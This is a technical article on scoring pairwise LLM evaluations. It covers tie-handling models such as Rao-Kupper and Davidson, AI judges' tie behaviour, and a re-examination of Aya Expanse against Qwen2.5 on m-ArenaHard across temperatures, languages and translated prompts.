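Tang and colleagues suspected that draws depend more on the prompt than on the models. They had GPT-4.1 rate the prompts of 3,000 LMArena votes from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely on prompts rated 0 for subjectivity. If 35% of votes are normally draws, about 48% would be draws on the easiest prompts.

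Draws were more common on very easy questions, which almost any model can answer, and on highly objective ones, which may have a single correct answer that both models give. The most subjective prompts produced fewer draws than average, possibly because people react more strongly to creative writing. No other difficulty or subjectivity rating made a significant difference, so these two properties don't explain most draws.

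Across all 106,000 LMArena votes, draws were about equally common whether the two models' ratings were close or far apart. The risk ratio for a draw fell only in the tenth of votes with the largest rating gaps, to between 0.89 and 0.96.

These results suggest another reason ties became more common after 2023. As models improve, more prompts become easy for both models in a comparison, so ties can increase even if the gaps between models stay the same.

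Arena visitors write their own prompts, so one language may have more ties than another because its speakers ask easier or more factual questions. A translated test such as m-ArenaHard uses the same prompts in every language, so differences in tie rates more likely come from the answers, the translation or the judge.

### When an AI judge calls a tie

A simple way to find out what an AI judge's ties mean is to give it pairs where the right verdict is already known. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) did this with search results, asking judges to choose between a more relevant and a less relevant passage. One judge, a Gemma model, picked the better passage in 50.4% of pairs, picked the worse one in 5.9% and called a tie in 43.7%. When it chose a passage, it was right 89.5% of the time.

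The paper concludes that the judges rarely mistake a bad passage for a good one but often fail to notice the difference. Under this judge, the better passages would score 72.2% if ties earned half credit and 50.4% if they earned none.

#### Instructions that produce ties

Zhao and colleagues found that the instructions can cause the same problem. They studied judges that favour answers with citations. A common remedy is to tell the judge to ignore citations, formatting and polish, and they tested whether a judge told this could still recognise a better answer.

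They built pairs of answers to factual questions in which one answer was plain and the other displayed citations. Two people checked the pairs that differed in quality, without knowing which answer was supposed to be better. A tie means something different in each group:

- **Same content.** The cited answer adds source labels but no new information, so a tie is the correct verdict.
- **Slight difference.** Both answers are correct, but the plain one is a little more specific. The two people agreed that it was better in only 1 of 100 pairs, so a tie reflects real uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues call this a calibrated tie.
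- **Moderate difference.** Both answers are correct, but the cited one leaves out a step in the evidence. Both people preferred the plain answer in 91 of 100 pairs. A tie here means that the judge has missed a difference that people can see.

The question in one moderate pair is where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled. Both answers give Coahuila, Mexico, and include evidence about a group called the Mascogos, but only the plain answer includes the evidence connecting them to the Black Seminoles.

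Five judges compared the moderate pairs in both orders, under five increasingly strict sets of instructions. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that were ties.

| Instructions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen2.5 14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Don't prefer an answer just because it looks cited | 0 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
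| Ignore citation format, length and polish | 1 | 9 | 17 | 10 | 3 |
| Judge correctness first, then completeness | 1 | 28.5 | 21 | 8 | 57 |
| Call a tie if both final answers are correct | 98 | 89 | 85 | 74.5 | 48 |

The last row is a stress test. Its instructions require a tie on these pairs, so a high tie rate shows only that the judge followed them. The row above is more revealing because its instructions make completeness the tiebreaker, and completeness is what separates these answers. Even so, Claude tied 42 of the 100 pairs and DeepSeek tied 33, while people tied only 9. The judges' counts apparently include any pair tied in either order. Based on the reported precision, people also tied only about five of Claude's 42 pairs and about five of DeepSeek's 33.

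The effect depends on the judge and the task. GPT-5.5 hardly changed until the final set of instructions. One test used 50 finance questions in which the weaker answer omitted a calculation step. Under the correctness-first instructions, Claude still chose the better answer 94% of the time, but DeepSeek's rate fell to 46%. The judges still spotted wrong answers well, so testing only correctness wouldn't have revealed the problem.

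The choice of judge could therefore change a win rate greatly. Under the correctness-first instructions and with half credit for ties, a model that produced the better answer in every moderate pair would score 99.5% with GPT-5.5 as judge, about 86% with Claude and 71.5% with Gemma. With no credit for ties, the Gemma score would drop to 43%.

Dropping the strict instructions isn't a good solution either. The two versions of each general-knowledge answer had the same content and should have tied, but when judges simply had to choose the better one, GPT-5.5 preferred the cited version 85.8% of the time, Claude 50.9% and DeepSeek 47.2%.

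Zhao and colleagues got better results by splitting the task in two. The judge first rewrites each answer as a list of claims, evidence and missing steps, without the citations, and then compares the lists. Each of the five judges chose the better moderate answer at least 96.5% of the time. The two steps cost five to six times as much as a single comparison. The judge may also already be evaluating the answers in the first step, since it has to note what each one leaves out.

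#### Ties that the judge did not declare

Some ties come from the scoring procedure. An evaluator may record a tie when the judge's reply is unreadable, or when the judge gives conflicting verdicts on the same two answers shown in opposite orders. In the web-text evaluation described earlier, such conflicts produced nearly all the ties.

If a judge gives conflicting verdicts when the order of two answers is swapped, this suggests that the answers were close enough for position to decide the verdict, but it doesn't show that they were equal. When Zhao and colleagues gave Claude and DeepSeek pairs of identical plain answers, both judges called a tie every time, in both orders. For at least those two judges, conflicting verdicts would therefore suggest that the answers differ in some way.

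Another way to check a tie is to run the judge again on the same pair. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) measures how often a judge's verdict changes between runs. It counts a change from a win to a tie as a full change, even though the score moves only half as far as it does in a change from a win to a loss. That seems right, because a tie that disappears on a second run probably reflects uncertainty in the judge.

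### Models that give ties their own probability

*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* calls it a heuristic to count each tie as half a win, and considers a model that gives ties their own probability more natural. Two such models are commonly used, Rao and Kupper's (1967) and Davidson's (1970). In both, each competitor has a positive strength, here a for model A and b for model B, and another parameter, ν, controls how common ties are.

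Rao and Kupper assumed that judges can't detect very small differences. A judge calls a tie whenever the difference it perceives is below a threshold, which equals the natural logarithm of ν:

P(A wins) = a / (a + νb)

P(B wins) = b / (νa + b)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)ab / ((a + νb)(νa + b))

With ν = 1 the threshold is zero, ties disappear and the formulas reduce to Bradley-Terry.

Davidson started from a different principle, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. He wanted the ratio of A's wins to B's wins to equal the ratio of their strengths, whether or not ties are possible. He also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities (the square root of their product):

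P(A wins) = a / (a + b + ν√(ab))

P(B wins) = b / (a + b + ν√(ab))

P(tie) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab))

Here ties disappear when ν = 0. Two equally strong models tie half the time when ν is 3 in the Rao-Kupper model and 2 in this version of Davidson's model.

#### The same ten comparisons under each model

If the reference model B has a strength of 1, the Rao-Kupper model exactly fits the earlier example of five wins, three ties and two losses with a = 2 and ν = 2. The probability of a win is 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5, of a loss 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2, and of a tie (3 × 2)/(4 × 5) = 0.3.

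Davidson's model fits them with a = 2.5 and ν of about 0.95. The term ν√(ab) is then 1.5, so the three probabilities are 2.5/5, 1/5 and 1.5/5. The table converts each strength into a lead in Elo points:

| Method | Strength of A relative to B | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Each tie as half a win | 1.86 | 108 |
| Rao-Kupper | 2.00 | 120 |
| Davidson | 2.50 | 159 |
| Ties excluded | 2.50 | 159 |

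The evidence is the same in every row, whatever the size of the lead. With only two competitors, Davidson's model sets the strength ratio equal to the ratio of wins to losses, so it gives the same result as excluding ties.

With more competitors, Davidson's model is closer to half credit. The numerator of the probability contains A's strength, a, when A wins and √a when A ties. When the probabilities of all the results are multiplied, the numerator therefore contains a raised to the power of A's wins plus half its ties. If every tested model is compared with the same reference and they all share one value of the tie parameter ν, Davidson's model ranks them in the same order as half credit does.

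This may help explain why the Davidson and Bradley-Terry models predicted new votes almost equally well when *Polyrating* (2024) compared them on Chatbot Arena data. For that comparison, the paper split Davidson's tie probability equally between the two competitors.

A multilingual evaluation can use one ν for all languages or a separate ν for each. The hypothetical model described earlier wins 70% of decided comparisons in both Hindi and Urdu, but it ties 2.0% of all comparisons in Hindi and 33.5% in Urdu. Counting each tie as half a win puts it 144 Elo points ahead in Hindi and 95 in Urdu. Davidson's model with a separate ν for each language puts it 147 points ahead in both. Which method is fairer depends on why the Urdu raters call more ties.

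#### Does a small rating gap lead to more ties?

Both the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models assume that ties become rarer as the gap in strength grows. Tang and colleagues found that rating gaps hardly affect how often draws occur, but this doesn't rule out Davidson's model, which also predicts a small effect. If equally strong models tie 35% of the time, Davidson's model predicts 34.1% ties at a gap of 100 Elo points and 31.5% at 200. The risk ratio at 200 points is therefore 0.90, close to what Tang and colleagues found for the largest gaps in their data. Their result is still good evidence that draws are a poor indicator of whether two models are close in strength.

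#### How the models compare on Chatbot Arena votes

Ameli and colleagues fitted 30 versions of the Bradley-Terry, Rao-Kupper and Davidson models to their 1.37 million votes, which covered 129 chatbots and 3,455 pairings. They found that a single tie parameter isn't enough, because some pairs of chatbots tie much more often than expected from their strengths. One reason could be that the two give similar answers, for instance when one chatbot is a further-trained version of the other.

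Ameli and colleagues solve this by letting ν vary from pair to pair. Giving each of the 3,455 pairings its own value would overfit, so they calculate ν from 1, 10 or 20 numbers per chatbot. The table shows the typical error in the predicted number of ties per pairing, with more weight on pairings with more votes. For the "new votes" columns, they fitted the models to 90% of the data and tested them on the rest. Because the two tests use different numbers of votes, errors are comparable only within a column.

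| Tie parameters | Rao-Kupper, fitted votes | Rao-Kupper, new votes | Davidson, fitted votes | Davidson, new votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all pairs | 103.5 | 67.4 | 109.8 | 70.0 |
| 1 per chatbot | 99.2 | 74.3 | 90.1 | 42.7 |
| 10 per chatbot | 23.1 | 32.1 | 25.7 | 31.4 |
| 20 per chatbot | 16.8 | 66.4 | 17.2 | 73.4 |

With 20 numbers per chatbot, the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models both fit the existing votes best but clearly overfit, predicting new votes about as badly as the original versions. With 10 numbers, their error on new votes is about half that of the originals. Neither model is clearly better overall.

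The rankings changed much less than the predictions across the versions that Ameli and colleagues compared. The top chatbots kept stable positions, while those lower down moved more. The rankings depended most on whether a version allowed the chatbots' performances to vary and be correlated, and less on how it handled ties. Counting a tie as half a win therefore works nearly as well for an evaluator who only needs to know which models are best, but predicting how often two models will tie requires one of the more detailed versions.

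*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* points out that Bradley-Terry and Davidson both place all models on a single scale of strength. If A tends to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A, no such scale fits, and the resulting ranking may be unstable or distorted.

### How much credit a tie should earn

If a score is meant to show which model writes better answers, the credit for a tie should reflect how likely the tested model's answer is to be better. A tie should therefore earn half credit when the answers are equal, or when the judge is unsure and neither model has an advantage. A lower weight takes credit away from both models, and the evidence on human votes and AI judges does not justify that.

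The results from Tang and colleagues support ignoring draws, not lowering λ. Ignoring a draw leaves both ratings unchanged, whereas setting λ to 0 scores it like a loss. If ties carry little information about the models, it makes sense to exclude them or give them less influence on the ratings, rather than penalise the model under test.

There is also evidence against discarding ties. Chen and colleagues trained translation and summarisation models on pairs of answers, some of them nearly equal in quality. Adding the near-equal pairs made the results worse when the training method treated one answer as the winner, but not when it used the Rao-Kupper or Davidson formulas to treat them as ties. Although this concerns training rather than scoring, it suggests that ties contain usable information if the method accounts for them.

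Ties on easy prompts deserve half credit as well, since both models did what was asked. If there are too many such ties, the evaluator should choose harder prompts before the test, as Arena-Hard does. Removing tied prompts afterwards would leave a different set of prompts for each model and make their scores harder to compare.

Half credit is hardest to justify when the judge misses real differences. If the tested model wins 70% of the decided comparisons, it probably also wrote the better answer in more than half of the ties. Excluding ties amounts to assuming that it did so in 70% of them, which is probably too high because judges are more likely to miss small differences than large ones. In that case, the best estimate lies between the two scores, which in the hypothetical Urdu example are 63.3% with half credit and 70% with ties excluded. An evaluator could narrow the range by having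 speakers of the language review a sample of the tied pairs.

A company that wants clear wins before it replaces a working system can still reasonably give ties a lower weight. It also has good reason to give no credit when both answers are bad, but it would need to record "both are bad" as a separate verdict, because an ordinary tie can also mean that both answers were excellent.

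## Aya Expanse against Qwen2.5 in 23 languages

Cohere was measuring win rates in several languages before m-ArenaHard existed. *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) compared Cohere's first Aya model, which follows instructions in 101 languages, with mT0 and mT0x, two models built on the same base. Each language had 200 test prompts translated from English. With GPT-4 as judge, Aya won on average 86% of comparisons with mT0x across ten languages, and 87% of comparisons with mT0 across the seven of those languages that mT0 had seen in training.

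When professional annotators judged Aya's answers in seven languages, the average fell to 77%. These win rates give no credit for ties, and the annotators called ties more often than GPT-4 did (15% against 3%). Without ties, both averages are about 90%, so on average GPT-4 and the annotators differed mainly in how often they called ties.

They differed more over individual languages. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that Aya won against mT0x.

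| Language | Human annotators | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 87.0 | 85.5 |
| English | 83.5 | 88.5 |
| Hindi | 79.5 | 89.1 |
| Serbian | 75.5 | 85.0 |
| Arabic | 73.5 | 85.5 |
| French | 72.0 | 87.0 |
| Russian | 66.0 | 89.0 |

GPT-4's win rates span about four points, while the annotators' span 21. Russian has Aya's lowest win rate from the annotators but its second highest from GPT-4. The annotators complained of grammar mistakes, especially in Russian and Serbian, and of numbered lists with meaningless phrases after each number. They sometimes preferred a shorter, cleaner answer from the other model, but these flaws didn't seem to affect GPT-4's judgments. Aya's answers also averaged 310 characters, against 49 for mT0's, and Üstün and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 favored longer answers.

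Human win rates based on one rater per prompt are uncertain too. When a second annotator judged the first 100 prompts, Aya's win rate over mT0x went from 72% to 58% in French and from 66% to 79% in Russian, though some of the difference may come from using half the prompts.

Aya was also compared with Bactrian-X, a model built on the mostly English Llama. Bactrian-X won 60% of the English comparisons, but Aya won an average of 82% in the other four languages. The comparison with Qwen2.5 shows a similar split between English and other languages.

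### A published lead and its re-examination

In *Aya Expanse*, Dang, Singh and colleagues (2024) introduced the next generation of these models, covering 23 languages. They created m-ArenaHard by translating Arena-Hard from English into the other 22 languages with Google Translate. They used GPT-4o to judge Aya Expanse directly against each competitor, rather than keeping Arena-Hard's fixed reference model. Averaged over the 23 languages, the 8-billion-parameter version won 55.7% of comparisons with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, 60.4% with Google's Gemma 2 9B and 70.6% with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

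In 2025 *Déjà Vu* repeated the Qwen comparison because the original had not tested whether the differences were statistically significant. Three of the paper's five authors worked at Cohere. Both models date from 2024, so the result is a poor guide to which model to use today. The comparison's lessons are about the method, which evaluators still apply to newer models. For example, *CroCo* (2026) uses m-ArenaHard 2.1 to compare models with Gemma 3.

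Each model answered every prompt five times. GPT-4o received the two answers in random order, wrote a short comparison, then chose one or declared a tie. Aya Expanse had an average net win rate of 0.49 (a lead of 49 percentage points). Its rate ranged from −0.21 in English, where Qwen2.5 won, to 0.93 in Hebrew.

That average, 0.49, is about four times the published lead. If about 1% of comparisons were ties, the published 55.7% win rate gives a net win rate of roughly 0.12, while a net win rate of 0.49 means winning about 74% of comparisons. *Déjà Vu* attributes the difference largely to temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each next word. At 0 the model always picks the likeliest word, and at 1.0 it samples from its full range of probabilities. The original evaluation used 0.75, while the repeat used 1.0 for both models to avoid tuning the setting for each one. The higher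 temperature turned out to hurt Qwen.

A later check in four languages, again on m-ArenaHard, shows how much the setting matters. The figures are net win rates for Aya Expanse.

| Language | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.75 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | +0.49 | +0.55 | +0.79 |
| Persian | +0.18 | +0.43 | +0.81 |
| Japanese | −0.10 | −0.03 | +0.43 |
| Portuguese | −0.12 | −0.15 | +0.19 |
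| Average of the four | +0.11 | +0.20 | +0.55 |

In Japanese and Portuguese, the winner depends on the temperature. Aya Expanse leads in both languages at 1.0, but Qwen2.5 leads at the two lower temperatures, though its Japanese lead at 0.75 is not significant. A likely reason is that a model gives more probability to wrong words in languages it is weaker in, and a high temperature makes it sample those words more often.

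The 0.49 therefore fairly describes these two models at temperature 1.0, but not how well each can write. The check doesn't include English or Hebrew, the two extremes, so it is unclear how much their scores would change.

The tie rule has little effect on scores in this check. Ties make up between 0.4% and 1.4% of the comparisons, so giving them half credit instead of none would add at most 0.7 points to a score. The temperature is more important to report, since changing it from 0 to 1.0 adds 31 points to Aya Expanse's share of wins in Persian.

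### Why a few Hebrew prompts are enough

*Déjà Vu* also recalculated the results with fewer prompts. A few were enough to show a significant lead in Hebrew, but 300 were not enough in Chinese.

The reason is the size of the lead. With almost no ties, each comparison counts as +1 or −1, and the 95% interval for a net win rate d over N prompts is approximately

d ± 1.96 × √((1 − d²) / N)

This is ±0.11 for two evenly matched models and 300 prompts. The difference for Chinese must have been about that size or smaller, since a larger one would have been significant.

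Hebrew has so few prompts to consider that an exact calculation is better. A net win rate of 0.93 means Aya Expanse wins about 96.5% of the time. If the models were equal, one or the other would win all six of six comparisons about 3% of the time, so six straight wins are significant at the usual 5% level. A model that wins 96.5% of comparisons has an 81% chance of winning six in a row. The table extends the calculation to smaller leads, treating prompts as independent and ignoring ties.

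| True net win rate | Comparisons won | Prompts needed for about an 80% chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 (Hebrew) | 96.5% | 6 |
| 0.49 (average) | 74.5% | 30 |
| 0.21 (size of the English gap) | 60.5% | 175 |
| 0.10 | 55% | 780 |
| 0.05 | 52.5% | 3,100 |

Halving the net win rate roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed to detect it. With the 500 prompts of m-ArenaHard, an evaluator has about a 61% chance of detecting a true net win rate of 0.10 and a 20% chance of detecting one of 0.05. Most multilingual test sets for free-form answers have fewer than 500 prompts. *Déjà Vu* reports that machine-translation researchers can usually separate even close systems with about 1,500 source texts.

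A non-significant result doesn't show that two models are equal. If each model won 150 of 300 Chinese prompts, the interval would still allow either one to win 55% of the time.

Six prompts are also too few to estimate the size of the Hebrew lead precisely. Six wins out of six are compatible with any true net win rate from 0.08 to 1, and those six prompts may not resemble the rest. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) sets a minimum of 15 items for any statistics and warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items.

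Having each model answer the 500 prompts five times reduces the chance variation between answers, but it doesn't add new prompts. If the 500 prompts happen to favour Qwen, all five rounds will favour it. The error bars on the language scores in *Déjà Vu* show the spread over the five rounds, so they indicate how stable the scores would be if the models answered the same prompts again, but not how much the scores would change with new ones.

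### Testing 23 languages at once

At a 5% significance level, a test of two equal models will wrongly show a difference one time in 20. An evaluator who tests 23 languages can therefore expect 23 × 0.05 = 1.15 false positives if the models are equal in all of them. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²³, or about 69%.

The simplest way to account for testing 23 languages is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. The level becomes 0.05/23, or about 0.002. With 500 prompts, a net win rate must then differ from zero by about 0.14 to be significant, compared with 0.09 for one language tested alone.

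At temperature 0, Qwen's leads in Japanese (0.10) and Portuguese (0.12) are each significant when tested alone, but neither would be after correcting for the 23 languages tested. Its Portuguese lead of 0.15 at temperature 0.75 would still be significant.

Bonferroni can be too strict, which makes real differences harder to detect. Arawjo criticises its use when comparisons share the same items and so tend to have correlated results. m-ArenaHard uses translations of the same 500 prompts in every language, so a set of prompts that happens to favour Aya Expanse in Czech probably favours it in Polish too. The expected number of false positives is still 1.15, but they are more likely to occur in several languages at once.

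The problem grows when an evaluator also compares many models. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, re-analysed a ranking of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. After correcting for all 36 possible pairs, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant. With 23 languages, nine models would make 828 comparisons. Few evaluators check at all. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics.

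Correcting for multiple tests does not remove a judge's bias, and with enough data even a slight bias becomes statistically significant. Suppose that two models are equally good, but GPT-4o favors the style of one, giving it a net win rate of 0.05. In one language with 500 prompts, that is about one standard error and would usually go undetected. Pooled over 23 languages, it would be more than five standard errors if the 11,500 comparisons were independent.

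Arawjo therefore advises against running significance tests on an AI judge's raw scores, even when the judge agrees well with people, and recommends prediction-powered inference instead. In this method, people judge a small random sample of the same answers, and the evaluator uses their judgments to estimate how far off the AI judge's scores are and to correct both the score and its confidence interval. A multilingual evaluation therefore needs human raters for every language in which the judge's errors might differ.

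### Which prompts each model wins

To explain the average result, *Déjà Vu* grouped the English, German, French and Chinese prompts by length and subject. Aya Expanse tended to win on shorter prompts and Qwen on longer ones. Aya Expanse also won on subjects such as food and music, while Qwen had a clear advantage in a group that combined mathematics, machine learning and puzzles.

The two patterns may be partly the same if technical prompts tend to be longer. To separate them, an evaluator would need to compare short and long prompts on the same subject.

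The overall score depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose Aya Expanse had a net win rate of +0.4 on general prompts and −0.3 on technical ones. It would lead by 0.19 on a test with 30% technical prompts and trail by 0.09 on one with 70%. Arena-Hard's deliberately difficult prompts may not represent what people ask in Greek or Vietnamese.

In the original evaluation, Aya Expanse 8B won 70.6% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B on m-ArenaHard and 83.9% on Dolly, a set of 200 easier prompts. Dang and colleagues attribute the higher Dolly scores to the easier prompts and to Aya Expanse's training on instructions from the same source. That training would inflate Aya's Dolly scores in any language.

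A breakdown by subject is more useful than a single average to someone choosing a model, and it takes little extra work because the verdicts already exist. However, each group has fewer prompts. If m-ArenaHard had ten equal subject groups, each would have 50 prompts per language and a margin of error of about ±0.28 for evenly matched models. Pooling several languages, as *Déjà Vu* did, would give each group more prompts, but it is suitable only if the pattern is similar in each language.

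### Changing the judge, the instructions or the order

*Déjà Vu* then repeated the Aya–Qwen comparison, changing one part of the procedure at a time. It replaced GPT-4o with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, reworded the judge's instructions, and switched the order of the two models' answers. The answer order and the wording of the instructions each shifted the win rates enough that an evaluator could use them to manipulate the result. The choice of judge also affected the result.

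The main experiment randomized the order of the answers, which controls for the effect of order but not for the effects of the wording or the judge. Averaging over several wordings would not solve this, because no wording is neutral, and a second judge would have its own biases.

Using a cheaper version of the same judge can change win rates considerably. When Dang and colleagues tried GPT-4o-mini in place of GPT-4o, Aya Expanse 8B's win rate over Gemma 2 9B was 9.3 points higher. They concluded that the smaller judge was biased towards Aya and reported the lower figures from GPT-4o. That choice was cautious, but a gap between two judges doesn't show which one is closer to human opinion. If ties were rare, a 9.3-point difference in win rate is a difference of nearly 0.19 in net win rate, which is more than Aya's published lead over Qwen.

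Even the name "GPT-4o" does not identify the judge precisely enough, because it covers several versions. The original evaluation used the August 2024 version, the repeat used the November version, and the translation experiment described below used the May version. Providers also withdraw old versions, after which nobody can reproduce the scores exactly. *Déjà Vu* recommends publishing the exact instructions, the answers and the verdicts with every score. If the answers are public, a later evaluator can at least show them to a new judge.

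Prompt wording also affects the scores and ranking of the models under test. *Déjà Vu* gave three models a German multiple-choice test, using six wordings of an English instruction to reply with only the letter of the answer. With a formal version, Llama 3.1 8B came first with 50.4%, ahead of Gemma 2 9B (48.2%) and Aya Expanse 8B (46.0%). With a chattier version, Llama came last with 48.2%, behind Gemma (49.6%) and Aya Expanse (48.9%).

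The percentages fit a test of 139 questions, so Llama went from first to last by getting three fewer right. The models were too close for either ranking to mean much. The largest change was for Aya Expanse, which got 68 questions right with the chatty version and 59 with an emphatic one that told it to send nothing else "whatever you do". None of this variation comes from a judge, and a pairwise evaluation has the same variation plus any that its judge adds.

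### Translating the prompts and back

Machine-translated prompts like those in m-ArenaHard can contain odd phrasing or errors, and a model that handles these well will score better than it would on prompts written by speakers of the language. In machine-translation research, test sentences that were already translations made the task easier and led to false claims that systems had matched human translators.

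To measure the effect of translation on win rates, *Déjà Vu* compared human-written prompts with versions translated into another language and back. It used 250 prompts per language in Arabic, Chinese, English, Portuguese and Turkish. The intermediate language was Portuguese for the English prompts and English for the rest. Four systems translated the prompts: Google Translate, the translation model NLLB, and two of Cohere's language models, Command A and Aya Expanse 32B.

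This experiment compares Aya Expanse 8B with Gemma 2 9B, using GPT-4o as judge. The table gives Aya Expanse's net win rate and the XCOMET score, which measures translation quality by how well the round-trip version matches the original prompt (higher is better).

| Prompts | Arabic | English | Portuguese | Turkish | Chinese | Average | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.29 | −0.21 | 0.18 | – |
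| Google Translate | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.42 | −0.19 | 0.20 | 93.7 |
| Command A | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.42 | −0.08 | 0.23 | 92.8 |
| NLLB | 0.68 | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 90.0 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 90.6 |

The main finding in *Déjà Vu* is that translation by Aya Expanse 32B raised Aya Expanse's average lead from 0.18 to 0.32. The lead rose less, to between 0.20 and 0.26, when the other three systems did the translating.

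If we treat the runs as independent and ignore ties, the rise with Aya's translations is about four standard errors and the rise with NLLB's is a little over two. The rises with Command A and Google Translate are small enough to be due to chance.

Chinese accounts for more than half of the total rise with Aya Expanse 32B's translations and most of the rise with NLLB's. Gemma won on the original Chinese prompts, but Aya Expanse won on the versions from these two translators, which were also the worst two into Chinese. The paper marks Gemma's original lead of 0.21 as not significant. However, the formula given earlier gives an interval of −0.33 to −0.09 for 250 prompts, so the change of winner is probably real. The rise in Turkish is more consistent, at 0.11 to 0.14 with all four translators.

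#### Why translation might favour Aya

*Déjà Vu* suggests that Aya Expanse was trained on many translated prompts and so handles their flaws better. A separate measurement offers some support. It correlated how well each prompt survived translation with how closely the model's answer matched its answer to the original prompt. A high correlation means that a model's answers depend heavily on translation quality. Averaged over the four translators, the correlation was 0.42 for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.37 for Gemma, 0.32 for Aya Expanse and 0.20 for Llama 3.1 8B. Aya Expanse was a little less sensitive than Gemma, but Llama was the least sensitive.

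Poor translation can't be the whole explanation, since NLLB's quality was slightly lower than Aya Expanse 32B's and its effect was smaller. A model may also do better on prompts phrased by a larger model from its own family, perhaps because the phrasing resembles its training data. The English results fit this idea, since Aya Expanse 32B translated English about as well as Google Translate by XCOMET, yet the lead rose by 0.14 with Aya's versions of the prompts and 0.03 with Google's. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) found a stronger form of this bias, in which each of three models favoured itself when it both wrote the test and judged it. The round-trip experiment differs because Aya only rephrased the prompts and GPT-4o was the judge. Evaluators can avoid this possible bias by using a translator unrelated to the models under test.

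The result is fairly reassuring for m-ArenaHard. Its creators used Google Translate, which had the smallest effect on the average, and they translated the prompts only once, while a round trip takes two translations. But m-ArenaHard's prompts are harder and more technical than the 250 in this experiment, so they may suffer more in translation. The benchmark was also used to compare Aya Expanse with Qwen, the model most sensitive to translation quality. Some of Aya's lead over Qwen outside English could come from this, but we can't calculate how much from an experiment with Gemma.

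*Déjà Vu* recommends prompts written in the target language where possible. If translation is unavoidable, it advises measuring translation quality on a sample and having people correct or adapt the prompts.

### What an average over languages hides

A plain average gives every language the same weight, so 0.49 combines a loss in English with an almost total victory in Hebrew and does not represent either result.

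Part of the variation reflects which languages each model was built for. Cohere trained Aya Expanse for exactly the 23 languages in the test. Alibaba says that Qwen2.5 supports 29 languages and names 13 of them, 12 of which are in the test. The named languages include Japanese and Portuguese but not Hindi or Persian. At the original evaluation's temperature of 0.75, Aya Expanse leads by an average of 0.49 in Hindi and Persian but trails by an average of 0.09 in Japanese and Portuguese. Its average across all four is a moderate lead of 0.20, although it doesn't have a moderate lead in any one of them.

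These are only four languages, and other unnamed ones may still be among the 29. But the choice of languages clearly affects who wins. A developer that tests its model on its own list of languages will usually get a better average than it would on a competitor's list, even if it does nothing dishonest. *Déjà Vu* therefore recommends grouping the results by whether each model supports the language. The average over languages that both models support shows which one writes better in them, and the results in the remaining languages show how much one model gains from its wider coverage.

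A user's own average may also differ, depending on how much they use each language. Suppose a company serves customers in these four languages. If each language has the same number of customers, Aya Expanse is the better choice at temperature 0.75. If more than about 84% of customers write in Japanese or Portuguese, split evenly between the two, Qwen is ahead on a weighted average. The company could also use Aya Expanse for Hindi and Persian and Qwen for Portuguese, an option the average doesn't show.

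Averaging over tasks causes a similar problem. *Déjà Vu* looked at a public leaderboard for 21 European languages, on which Qwen2-7B had the best average and Mixtral-8x7B came second. But Mixtral consistently beat Qwen2 on MMLU, and in languages with less training data, it did so much worse on school mathematics problems that other models took second place. Someone who needed factual knowledge in a major language would have chosen the wrong model from the overall ranking.

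Publishing every language's score with its interval solves most of this with little extra work. Lushtaku and colleagues do so for four languages on a version of m-ArenaHard with localised prompts. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, scores 0.42 in Arabic (interval 0.39 to 0.47) and 0.58 in Chinese (0.54 to 0.62). The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. But a win rate can't show whether the model writes better in Chinese or the reference model is weaker there. Cohere later moved to rating answers individually for its Tiny Aya models.

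## Do AI judges favour answers in some languages?

A model that writes equally well in every language can still have different win rates across them if the judge is more accurate in some than in others. A judge might make more mistakes comparing two Swahili answers than two English ones, which can affect every comparison in a multilingual test. It might also prefer one language when the two answers are in different languages, but this matters only when a model replies in the wrong language.

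### Accuracy when both answers share a language

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested for both problems using exam questions. They started with MMMLU, a professional translation of the English multiple-choice test MMLU into 14 languages. They paired each correct answer with the next option on the list (or the first, if the correct answer came last), so they knew which answer should win. They dropped questions whose options contained only formulas or similar material, which left 11,478 questions in each of 15 languages.

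Seven judges compared the pairs: GPT-5.1, two Qwen3 models, Llama 3.3 70B, Aya Expanse 32B, and two models trained for judging, Prometheus 2 and the multilingual M-Prometheus 14B. They were told to ignore the language of the answers, and they had to reply with "1" or "2", so they couldn't call a tie. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and its accuracy is the average across the two orders.

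The judges were most accurate in European languages such as English and Italian, less accurate in Asian languages such as Chinese and Indonesian, and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. Llama 3.3 70B was one of the two best open models overall, but its accuracy in Swahili and Yoruba was close to chance. Changing the judge wouldn't remove the gap, because the stronger judges were generally stronger in every language and the same languages were hard for most of them.

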